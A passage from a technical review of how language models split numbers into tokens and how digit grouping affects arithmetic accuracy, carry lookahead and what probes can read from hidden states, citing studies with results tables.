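The two studies do not fully agree on subtraction. Hugging Face found no significant difference in subtraction, multiplication or division. Zheng and colleagues report a single figure for addition and subtraction combined. If half of their questions were subtractions and regrouping did not help with those, accuracy in addition would have had to rise by about 67 percentage points. It seems more likely that subtraction improved too, at least for ten-digit numbers.

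A regular split does not always help a model that is already trained. Llama 3 learned arithmetic with three-digit chunks, and when Hugging Face split its numbers into single digits instead, its accuracy dropped quickly once numbers had more than a few digits. This result does not show how well single digits work in a model that has always used them.

### Training models with different chunk sizes

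Singh and Strouse describe the ideal experiment as training the same model on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers. They point out that three-digit tokens fit more text into the same number of tokens, so models trained on equal numbers of tokens would see different amounts of data.

Hugging Face ran an experiment fairly close to this one. It trained models with about 1.45 billion parameters on roughly 120 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code, then tested them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with whole numbers and decimals. The table shows average accuracy when the prompt included five solved examples.

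| Digits | Byte pair encoding only | Three-digit, left-to-right | Three-digit, right-to-left | Single-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Giving each digit its own token led to much higher accuracy on numbers with three or more digits. Grouping digits from right to left was only a few percentage points more accurate than grouping them from left to right, and it was not more accurate in multiplication. These smaller differences are less certain because the researchers estimated how much results vary by chance for only one of the tokenizers, by repeating its training.

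Another weakness of the comparison between single digits and chunks is that the tokenizers came from different models and had vocabularies of different sizes. To keep the total number of parameters equal, the researchers gave models with larger vocabularies fewer layers, which could also affect arithmetic. The two three-digit models share a vocabulary, so the comparison between them does not have this problem.

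Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*. (This is not the group that studied Fourier features.) They used five models from the open Pythia series, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They converted the numbers directly into base 10, 100 or 1,000 instead of relying on a tokenizer, and used one token for each digit in that base, so a token in base 1,000 covers three decimal digits.

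Each model trained on between 8,192 and 524,288 additions or multiplications of numbers with up to ten digits, and was then tested on new problems. Among models that started from random weights, those using base 10 needed less data to reach the same performance in both addition and multiplication. This advantage did not shrink as the models grew.

The paper's examples group digits from the right, so chunks in the same position have the same place value. The poor results for base 1,000 therefore have a different cause from GPT-3.5's errors. The researchers attribute the base 1,000 results to how often each token appears in their data. Each base 10 token appeared at least ten times as often as each token in the larger bases.

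In base 10, a column has only 100 possible pairs of digits to add, while in base 1,000 it has a million possible pairs of chunks. Even the largest training set contained at most about two million columns of chunks, since ten-digit numbers have four chunks each. Every pair of digits could therefore appear thousands of times in training, but a pair of chunks only about twice on average. To add pairs of chunks that were rare or absent in training, a model has to learn how the chunks relate to one another, for instance by representing their digits.

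The gap was smaller in models pretrained on ordinary text. In these models, the three bases performed about equally well on addition, but base 10 still had an advantage on multiplication, even though Pythia's tokenizer uses tokens with several digits.

In these experiments, larger chunks did help models add numbers with more digits than they had trained on, but only when the numbers needed no extra tokens. A base-1,000 model that had trained on text before learning addition got 90% of sums right when one number had 11 digits and the other had up to eight. It had not trained on 11-digit numbers, but they take four tokens, the same as ten-digit numbers. Accuracy fell to zero when a number needed a fifth token. In base 10, the eleventh digit already needs an extra token. When asked to add 3 to 83186863480, a base-10 model dropped the final 0 and answered 8318686351.

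*Number Cookbook* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) also compares chunk sizes, using models with 0.9 billion parameters trained on whole-number addition, decimal addition and whole-number multiplication. The tokenizers allowed up to one, two or three digits in a token. Single digits gave the best results in all three tasks, and their advantage was larger on problems outside the range of the training data. Two-digit and three-digit tokenizers improved in larger models but never clearly did better than single digits.

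Another experiment split numbers at random positions, so that models saw the same number divided in different ways. This made models with multi-digit tokenizers more accurate on numbers longer than those in training, but models with single-digit tokenizers were still better.

In all three studies, accuracy is higher when numbers are split into single digits, but the split also changes how many digits of the answer the model has to produce at once. Baeumel and colleagues examine how much of the difference in accuracy comes from this.

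Developers also consider more than arithmetic accuracy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may accept more training in return for the lower running costs of splitting numbers into larger chunks.

*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tests whether improving arithmetic weakens general language ability. One method transfers a language model to a tokenizer with controlled digit chunks through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The paper also tests special encodings for numbers and models that read individual bytes. None of these approaches gave a better combination of arithmetic and language ability than ordinary byte pair encoding. Splitting numbers into single digits may therefore help a small model learn arithmetic from scratch but not be worth adopting in an existing general-purpose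 model.

### Recent frontier models

More capable models still make errors that follow token boundaries. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested seven systems on adding pairs of equally long numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew in every system that did not run code, and most of them were already making errors at 20 digits.

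GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. OpenAI's tokenizer splits numbers of these lengths evenly into three-digit tokens, while numbers of other lengths end with a token of one or two digits.

Many of the wrong answers matched the sum you would get by shifting one of the numbers sideways before adding. For example, shifting 123456 one place to the right before adding it to 555555 is the same as adding 123456 to 5555550, so the answer starts with 567900 instead of 679011. Bie and colleagues called an error a misalignment if at least the first six digits matched such a sum, which would rarely happen by chance.

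The most common shift was three places in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place in Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which is one full token in each model. Bie and colleagues used the companies' token counters to infer how Claude and Gemini split numbers. Claude's counter adds one token for every three digits, rounded up, and Gemini's adds one for every digit.

GPT-5's pattern probably has a different cause from the errors in GPT-3.5. When two random numbers have the same length, the answer has one more digit than they do about 60% of the time, whether or not that length is a multiple of three. If GPT-5 failed mainly on these longer answers, its accuracy should not rise at every third length. Bie and colleagues suggest that mixing full and partial chunks makes the numbers harder to line up.

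Larger chunks may also help with alignment. The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because a 60-digit number has 60 tokens to keep track of instead of 20. But the models compared come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than comparisons between models trained on the same data.

Changing the split would not remove all the errors. Many occurred at columns that add up to 9 or 10, where the model carried a 1 when it should not have, or failed to carry one. Bie and colleagues found that these errors mostly behaved like independent accidents. If the chance of an error at each such column is p, the chance of getting all n of them right is

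(1 − p)ⁿ.

About one column in five is of this kind, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. Even if the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 15 right only 86% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1's most common errors were in carrying, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python program and so did not have to add in chunks. Its remaining errors came from not using the program or from copying the result incorrectly.

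A second recent study shows why commas alone are not a reliable test of grouping. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on the same 336 calculations in several formats. Some of the models did at least as well with ordinary commas as with plain numbers. Gemini, whose tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, did consistently worse with formatted numbers.

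The format also affected accuracy when the digits were grouped the same way. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 split the digits of 922,436.38 and 922.436,38 identically, but the odds of a correct answer were about a tenth as high with the second format, after controlling for other differences. Without further context, a model may read the full stop as a decimal point. Solved examples improved accuracy considerably, which may explain why the choice of separator made little difference in Singh and Strouse's test with eight examples.

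Neither of these studies changes only the grouping. The cleanest tests are still those on the 8-billion-parameter Llama models from 2024, and no published test appears to have isolated grouping in a frontier model that reasons at length or uses tools. Such a model could rewrite the numbers before adding them, as GPT-3.5 did when prompted. An awkward split might then have little effect on the final answer but make the model use more tokens to reach it.

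### Encoding a number as one token

Some researchers want to avoid this problem by not splitting numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, propose BitTokens, which represent any number as one token. The token contains the binary form that computers use for decimal numbers, with a sign, a power of two and a fraction. The number 578, for example, is 1.12890625 × 2⁹. BitTokens are meant to let models learn arithmetic without long chains of reasoning.

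FoNE, which builds embeddings from waves, also uses one token per number. Dutulescu and colleagues propose a related approach in which the model's input reflects the number's value. However, the special number encodings in the ICML comparison did not improve on byte pair encoding once the researchers accounted for general language ability.

FoNE's embeddings represent each number as a single token, but they also give the model the digits in a regular form that it would otherwise have to learn, so FoNE's much smaller need for training data doesn't show that splitting itself makes arithmetic hard. In Zhou, Wang and colleagues' experiments, base 1,000 used fewer tokens than base 10 but didn't provide this structure, and the models learned more slowly. Three-digit chunks therefore probably make arithmetic harder mainly because the model has to learn which digits each chunk contains and, with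 left-to-right grouping, the chunk's place value.

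## Does the split matter for what the model reads or for what it must write?

An ordinary language model uses the same tokenizer to split the numbers in the question and the answer. Most comparisons of splitting schemes therefore change both at once and can't show which change affects accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues (2026) argue that how the answer is split matters more. To test this, they trained small models that could read numbers in one form and write them in another.

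### Three digits in one pass

A model that writes 578 as one token has to determine all three digits in one forward pass. A model with single-digit tokens can determine the 7 and the 8 in later passes, when it can also use the digits it has already written.

Training works on the same units. At each step it compares the model's prediction with one correct token, and the penalty, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. For an answer of one token, the loss is

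L = −ln p(578).

For an answer of three tokens, it is

L = −ln p(5) − ln p(7 | 5) − ln p(8 | 5, 7),

where p(7 | 5) is the probability of writing 7 after 5. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the whole answer right in both cases. With single digits, however, the task consists of three choices among ten options instead of one choice among a thousand.

Baeumel and colleagues add that the loss on a whole-number token gives no credit for partly correct answers. This is true of a single guess, but the loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token. Suppose a model can predict only that the answer ends in 8. It can divide its probability among the 100 numbers from 0 to 999 that end in 8, which lowers the loss from ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 to ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Predicting the 8 lowers the total loss of a model with single-digit tokens by the same amount, but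 the whole-number model first has to learn which 100 of its tokens end in 8.

They derive the "minimal computation hypothesis" from this argument: a model computes what its next token requires, and training puts no direct pressure on it to compute more. Training could still put indirect pressure on the hidden state at the equals sign to help with later digits, because later tokens can draw on that state. The hypothesis also makes no direct prediction about results that a model needs but never writes down, since no output token determines their form.

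### Splitting the question and the answer separately

The experiment used four-layer transformers with about 3.4 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of Llama 3 8B. They learned to add two numbers with a sum of at most 999. Their shared vocabulary had a token for every number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could write the question and the answer each as single digits or as whole numbers, which gave four combinations.

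They wrote the digits in reverse, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The units then come first, so any carry into a digit comes from columns the model has already added. For models that use only whole-number tokens, reversing the digits relabels the tokens without changing the task. The loss covered only the answer, so the model never had to predict the numbers in the question.

They trained 720 models, using three learning rates, six strengths of a penalty on large weights, and ten random starts for each combination. Each model trained for up to 200,000 steps of 256 problems and was tested on 500 other problems.

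The main evidence for their claim comes from training curves at one setting, a learning rate of 0.0001. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote whole numbers were less accurate and often failed to learn the task fully. Whether the question contained digits or whole numbers made little difference to the curves.

The final accuracies tell a different story. The table shows the averages for the five best models of each combination.

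| Question | Answer | Whole answer correct | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

When numbers in both the question and the answer are split into digits, switching only the answer to whole numbers lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and switching only the question lowers it by 1.4. Accuracy falls steeply only when both use whole numbers. By this measure, the question and the answer matter about equally, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that performance depends on the output and is largely unaffected by the input.

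The learning rate helps explain why the table and the curves seem to disagree. The five best models that read digits and wrote whole numbers all used a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate used for the published curves. They reached their best accuracy after 30,000 to 100,000 steps. Writing whole numbers may therefore make training more sensitive to its settings without preventing a model that reads digits from learning the task. The table also shows the best results rather than typical ones, because it includes only five models from the 180 runs for each combination.

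When models read and wrote whole-number tokens, nearly every wrong answer had the wrong last digit. Models that read single digits and wrote whole-number tokens almost always got the last digit right. Fu and colleagues similarly found that training on single-token sums below 1,000 left the last digit unreadable in a model's embeddings. A model that sees only whole-number tokens has to learn the last digit of each one, and the errors suggest that reading single digits removes much of that work.

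### Which digits a probe finds at the equals sign

Baeumel and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states at the equals sign, just before each model started its answer. In models that wrote whole numbers, linear probes could recover all three digits of the answer by the last layer. In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could recover only the units digit, which came first in the reversed answer. Their last-layer accuracy was 11% or 12% for the tens and 10% or 18% for the hundreds, depending on how the model read the question, where chance is 10%.

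The result for whole-number answers is unsurprising, because the last hidden state determines which token the model writes. In the models that used whole numbers on both sides, a linear probe read the units digit poorly, while a probe with an extra non-linear layer did much better. The missing digits in the other models are stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because these models could have computed the whole sum at the equals sign but apparently did not.

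The result is less clear for models that read whole numbers and wrote digits. At the two middle layers, the non-linear probe predicted the tens and hundreds digits better than chance, but the researchers suspect that the probe was doing part of the addition itself.

If they are right, the input may still explain why this happened in only one combination. A model that reads 347 as one token may bring all three digits to the equals sign when it needs only the 7. If each digit has its own token, the model can bring just the 7. The probe would then have the digits it needs to add the tens and hundreds only in the first case. Probing for the digits of the two addends at the same layers would test this.

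### Digits in normal order

Reversed digits fit the minimal computation hypothesis because the model can work out each digit of the answer without looking ahead. In normal order, the model has to write the hundreds digit first, which may depend on a carry from the tens, which may depend on a carry from the units. The loss at the equals sign still covers only the first digit, but the model can't reliably predict that digit without working out part of the rest.

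Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits in normal order. Of the models they selected for probing, all those that wrote one digit at a time got every test problem right. Models that wrote each number whole averaged about 96% when the question was split into digits and 90% when its numbers were whole. These results are stronger evidence than the reversed-digit results that the split matters for what the model must write.

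Later digits also became easier for a linear probe to predict. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the last layer in models that wrote single digits.

| Question | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, normal order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

The researchers conclude that models represent future digits when computing the current digit requires them. But that computation requires only the carry, not the future digits themselves, and the carry alone would help a probe predict those digits a little. The tens digit of the answer is more likely to be low if the tens produce a carry and high if they don't, so guessing 0 with a carry and 9 without one is right about 19% of the time. For the units digit, the carry into the hundreds raises the best possible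 accuracy only to about 11%.

Models that read single digits were not far above these levels, at 29% and 13%, so they may have represented little more than the carry. Models that read whole numbers were far above these levels and had apparently computed much of the sum before writing its first digit, although their output required no more than that of the other models. The two groups differed only in how they read the question, so this difference clearly affected what was readable inside them.

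A model that writes the units first may still not learn to add as people do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to add four numbers with one token per digit. During training, the models mastered the answer's digits in a different order from the one in which people work them out, whether the answer was written in normal or reversed order.

### How far pretrained models look ahead

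In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied carries in models trained on ordinary text. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, which gives no carry on its own. But the units add up to 12, and the carried 1 raises the tens to 10, which changes the first digit of the answer from 3 to 4. A model that writes one digit at a time has to work through these carries before it writes the first digit.

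The test used 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B write an answer one digit at a time, while Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token. The table shows how often each model got the first digit of the answer right.

| Pattern | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
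| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 10 or more | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% | 100% |

Mistral and Gemma made almost all their errors where the tens add up to 9, the only case in which the tens alone do not determine the carry. The researchers propose that models look ahead by exactly one digit. When a model adds k numbers, the carry out of the units column is at most

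c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the digits in the next column add up to t, the carry from that column lies between ⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋. Under the proposed rule, the model chooses at random when these two values differ. For 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28 and the units can carry up to 3. The total is therefore between 28 and 31, and the model has to guess whether to carry 2 or 3.

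The paper predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit for two numbers, because only one of the 19 possible totals from 0 to 18 is ambiguous. But these totals are not equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the rule is right only 95% of the time. More generally, the last digit of t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and c_max of these ten values are ambiguous. The expected accuracy is therefore

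1 − c_max / 20.

The next table compares both predictions with results from an early version of the paper. Each row covers 5,000 problems, all with three-digit addends, and the prompts contained no solved examples.

| Numbers added | Rule, paper's estimate | Rule, random digits | First digit, Mistral | First digit, Gemma | Whole answer, Mistral | Whole answer, Gemma | Whole answer, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
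| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 64.9% | 66.4% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% | 41.7% | 37.6% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% | 20.4% | 15.1% | 25.9% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 5.5% | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3.7% |

The rule roughly predicts first-digit accuracy for sums of up to five numbers. The paper treats it as an upper limit, but some models exceeded it. In the published version, Gemma 2 9B got the first digit of two-number sums right 98.8% of the time. The carry patterns also show that models look more than one digit ahead at least some of the time, though seemingly not reliably. A model that ignored the units could not average more than 50% across the two patterns in which the tens add up to 9, because only the units distinguish them. Mistral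 averaged 74% and Gemma 84%.

Limited lookahead also explains only part of the decline in whole-answer accuracy. The last digit of a sum never depends on a carry, yet Mistral's accuracy on it fell from 95% when adding two numbers to 64% when adding four. Some of these errors may follow from errors in earlier digits. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that wrongly starts with 4 tends to answer 400. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that wrongly starts with 3 tends to answer 391 rather than 301. The remaining digits bring the answer close to the correct value, which suggests that the model estimates the answer's size as well as its digits.

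*The Lookahead Limitation* used linear probes at the equals sign to predict the digits of a two-number sum. In Mistral and Gemma 2, the probes predicted the first digit well, the second less well, and the third correctly less than 24% of the time at every layer. In Llama 3, they predicted all three with high accuracy.

Llama 3 can handle a chain of carries within one token, so the researchers gave it sums with six-digit answers, which it has to write as two tokens. For 111382 + 111634 = 223016, it writes 223 and then 016. The final 3 in the first token depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on this digit dropped sharply in such sums, but not when the carry started in the hundreds. The 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. Llama 3 works out all the digits of the token it is about to write, but reliably takes into account only the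 first digit of the next token. This is good evidence for the output account in a pretrained model.

An intervention on Gemma 2 9B shows how one-digit lookahead may work. *Modular Arithmetic* found a group of neurons for the tens that was active while the model prepared to write the hundreds. In 200 trials, the researchers replaced this group's activations with those from a sum whose tens produced a carry. For example, while solving 347 + 231 = 578, the model received activations from 347 + 482 = 829. The probability of writing the original first digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of writing 6 rose by 48.8. The neurons for the tens therefore pass on the carry before the model writes the tens digit.

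### From small models to production models

No one appears to have repeated the two-by-two experiment at production scale, where models use the same tokenizer for reading and writing. Baeumel and colleagues argue that their reasoning applies to models of any size, because all of them learn by predicting one token at a time. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from very small models and three-digit addition, and that they can't predict how large the effect would be in practice.

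Ordinary pretraining also separates input from output less cleanly than their experiment does. A language model learns to predict all the text it sees, including the numbers in a question, so every number token is also an output. Later training can reward complete solutions, and models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Both change what a model has to compute in a single pass.

In the experiment, the small models found writing whole numbers harder to learn, and it was never more accurate. Yet Llama 3, which writes whole numbers up to 999 as single tokens, was better than Mistral and Gemma at three-digit addition. These pretrained models differ in too many ways to attribute this to their tokens alone. A plausible explanation is that whole-number tokens are hard to learn, but a model with enough training can use them to write a three-digit sum without having to look ahead.

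There is some evidence that the input matters too for larger models. When Singh and Strouse used commas to regroup digits for GPT-3.5, accuracy improved more when the commas appeared in both the question and the answer than when they appeared only in the answer. This test changed how digits were grouped rather than how many each token contained, but we would not expect the difference if only the output mattered.

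Errors in recent frontier models are consistent with limited lookahead but don't establish it. Bie and colleagues found many mistakes at columns whose total, including any carry from the right, is 9 or 10. One-digit lookahead fails when the digits themselves add up to 9, which is true of only about half of these columns. In the rest, the digits add up to 8 or 10, and the next column alone determines the carry. Counting errors separately for these two groups would show whether frontier models have the same weakness.

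GPT-5, at least, probably does not follow a strict one-digit rule. A 100-digit sum has about ten columns whose digits add up to 9, so a model that guessed at each of them would get the whole sum right about once in a thousand attempts. GPT-5 got most sums right even at lengths close to 100 digits. But it may have worked through them before answering, in which case the result does not show how far it looks ahead in one pass.

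### Comparing models on arithmetic benchmarks

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers from four major computational linguistics conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL). They searched titles for words such as "math" and "arithmetic", then kept the papers that gave language models numerical problems to solve.

| How the paper treats number tokenization | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions how models split numbers | 11 |
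| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without mentioning the difference | 83 |
| Tests only one type of model and does not mention the split | 20 |
| Includes a model whose tokenizer is not public, so the comparison is unclear | 6 |

Of the 11 papers that mentioned the split, only three compared models with different schemes and discussed what this meant for the comparison. None described it as a difference in what the models had to write. The survey could have missed relevant papers because it relied on words in titles and the researchers' own classifications.

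On the two-number sums in *The Lookahead Limitation*, Llama 3 got 99.2% right and Mistral 93.4%. Most of Mistral's errors were in the first digit, which it got wrong in 5.4% of the problems. Mistral had to anticipate carries that Llama 3 could settle within a single token, so the gap does not show that Llama 3 is better at reasoning about numbers. Llama 3 would also have to anticipate carries on six-digit sums.

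Baeumel and colleagues do not claim that this undermines all 83 comparisons. The effect could be negligible on word problems where the numbers are small and the model writes out its steps, and large on long sums that it must answer without doing so. They recommend that papers report how each model splits numbers and, where possible, compare models that write them in the same way. Such comparisons would remove one source of confusion, but models with the same tokenizer can still differ in size, training data and later training.

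## At which token and layer can a written number be read?

If a number is one token, a probe can read it before the first layer. Llama 3 has a separate embedding for every number from 0 to 999, so the embedding of 578 already identifies all three digits. Longer numbers are split. Llama 3 splits 8302080 into 830|208|0, and the last token has the same embedding as any other 0. A probe can read the rest of the number at that position only after attention has copied it there from the earlier tokens. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the hidden state at 830 lacks the later digits and the number's length at every layer.

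Even a one-token number is easier to read in the middle layers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* found that these layers concentrate information about the number in a small set of features. The first and last layers spread it over most of their features, where it mixes with information about the surrounding language.

### What the model knows after each token

The table shows 8302080 under the three schemes. A model can tell a digit's position from the left as soon as it reads the digit, but the position from the right, which determines the place value, depends on how many digits follow.

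| Scheme | Token just read | Digits seen | Positions known from the left | Positions known from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit | 8 | 8 | 1st | None |
| Single-digit | 3 | 83 | 1st to 2nd | None |
| Single-digit | 0 | 830 | 1st to 3rd | None |
| Single-digit | 2 | 8302 | 1st to 4th | None |
| Single-digit | 0 | 83020 | 1st to 5th | None |
| Single-digit | 8 | 830208 | 1st to 6th | None |
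| Single-digit | 0 | 8302080 | All | None until the next token |
| Left-to-right | 830 | 830 | 1st to 3rd | None |
| Left-to-right | 208 | 830208 | 1st to 6th | None |
| Left-to-right | 0 | 8302080 | All | All |
| Right-to-left | 8 | 8 | 1st | Only the place within the group of three |
| Right-to-left | 302 | 8302 | 1st to 4th | Only the place within each group |
| Right-to-left | 080 | 8302080 | All | Only the place within each group, until the next token |

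When 8302080 is split into single digits, the place value of each digit is still uncertain after the seventh token, because an eighth digit might follow. The next token, such as a space or an equals sign, shows that the number has ended. Left-to-right grouping into threes reveals the end of this number sooner, because a token with only one or two digits must be the last. This doesn't work when the number's length is a multiple of three. For example, 830|208 could be all of 830208 or the start of 8302080.

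Right-to-left grouping makes part of a digit's place value available immediately. The 2 in the token 302 must count units, thousands, millions or a higher power of 1,000, but the model can't determine which until the number ends. Under any scheme, the surrounding text can help the model predict the place value earlier. In a list of years, for example, the fourth digit is probably the last.

A probe at a number's last token can work even if the model has no information that the number has ended. The researcher chooses the token where the number ends, so the units digit is always the latest digit, the tens digit is the one before it, and so on. Levy and Geva's probes usually recovered all four digits of a number such as 1375 from Mistral, although nothing followed the number to show that it was complete.

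### How attention gathers the pieces

The most detailed evidence about how models join tokens, a process called detokenization, comes from words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example in which neurons responded to "Libertarian" although the tokenizer had split it into Libert|arian. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) found that in layers 1 and 2, Llama 2 7B attended more to the earlier pieces of a split word than to the tokens before an unsplit word. In layers 3 to 17, the comparison was reversed.

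In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B, giving the model po|or, for example, instead of "poor". At a late layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with that of the unsplit word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.91 for po|or but only 0.48 for err|or, so a model does not always join the pieces successfully.

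To find which parts of the network join the pieces of a word, researchers copied the output of one component from the run for a successful word into the run for an unsuccessful one. They then measured how much closer the final hidden state moved to that of the successful word. "Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, so only attention can bring the difference between them to that piece. For such pairs, copying the attention output at the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap. For pairs with the same first piece, such as fo|lder and fo|od, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the output of that layer's MLP closed 53%. Attention thus brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

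Longer words needed a few more layers. When Busigin and Pinter copied the whole hidden state at the last piece, they closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six (counting layers from zero). Each middle piece helped pass information along within a window of two or three layers, and this window came about one layer later for each position further along the word.

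The same two steps appeared in twelve models. Models that use rotary position encoding, the method used in Llama to represent token order, closed 80% of the gap within one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position took five to ten.

Numbers may behave differently from words split into pieces, because the network can turn the pieces of "poor" into its existing representation of the single token, but Llama 3 has no single token for 8302080. Researchers could still apply the method to shorter numbers by giving Llama 3 the tokens 5|7|8 and comparing the result with its single token for 578.

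### Layer curves for numbers

Levy and Geva's results for numbers fit a similar pattern across layers. The accuracy of their circular probes varied considerably from layer to layer and was especially low in the first three, so they left those layers out of their averages.

Before the first layer, a probe on a number's last token has only that token's vector to work with, which limits its accuracy. The test covered the numbers from 1 to 2,000. Mistral's last token is always one of ten digits, so a probe could get at most 10 of the 2,000 numbers right, or 0.5%. In Llama, the limit is 50%, because the numbers up to 999 are single tokens and the rest end in a one-digit token. Any accuracy above these limits must come from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. From layer 3 onwards, the probes averaged over 90% in both models, so a few layers were enough to combine this information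 for most numbers, even though some were four tokens long.

The timing also explains why Levy and Geva changed digits at layer 3. Their probes were accurate by that layer, and they expected that the number had not yet reached the position where the model writes its answer.

### How far back the last token reaches

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested much longer numbers. The researchers inserted numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news articles and used sinusoidal probes to try to read every chunk from the hidden state at the last token. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the probes recovered the chunk just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly when numbers had more than three tokens, and it was close to zero for the chunk five tokens back.

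The last token of 830|208|0 is therefore a reasonable place to look for the whole number, but the last token of an 18-digit number is not. The early chunks of the longer number can still be available to the model, because later layers can access their hidden states directly through attention. To read the whole number, a researcher has to probe several of its tokens.

Tuned Lens, a general-purpose tool that converts a hidden state into a prediction of the model's eventual output, gave different results. It recovered number chunks from at most two tokens back, and only about half the time. Because it predicts the model's output, it can easily miss a chunk that the model has stored for another purpose.

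### Remainders of numbers up to 999,999

Fu and colleagues also used linear probes to predict remainders from the last token of split numbers, at a middle layer of seven models. The remainders after division by 10, 100 and 1,000 are the number's last one, two and three digits. On the κ scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored at least 0.98 for 10, at least 0.96 for 100 and between 0.88 and 0.99 for 1,000. For division by 7, they scored between −0.02 and 0.03.

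The researchers call this a harder test than probing one-token numbers because the last token does not identify the whole number, but that token often identifies the remainder after division by 1,000. Llama 3 splits 830208 into 830|208, so the last token contains the last three digits, and a probe can read them without attention. Only shorter numbers test whether attention combines digits from both tokens. For example, 83020 becomes 830|20, and its remainder is 20, or 020 when written with three digits. The leading 0 comes from the first token.

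How informative the results are therefore depends on how the researchers chose the numbers, which they do not describe. About 90% of the numbers had six digits if the researchers sampled evenly from the whole range, but only a third did if they made four, five and six digits equally common. The table compares their results for three Llama models with the κ a probe would reach if it read the last token perfectly and guessed any missing digits.

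| Remainder after division by | Measured κ, Llama 3 models | Last token only, numbers drawn evenly | Last token only, lengths equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | No figure | 0.09 | 0.04 |

If the numbers were drawn evenly, the last token alone could account for nearly all of the Llama results. If all lengths were equally common, the scores for 100 and 1,000 would be good evidence that the model had gathered digits from the first token. The remainder after division by 10,000 would be informative in either case, because it always requires at least one digit from the first token. Fu and colleagues say their finding extends to 10,000 but give no figures for it.

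Their results for GPT-2 are stronger evidence of gathering. Its irregular tokenizer can leave only one or two digits in a number's last token, as in 225|1 and 22|50, yet κ for 1,000 was 0.98 in the smallest version and 0.99 in the largest.

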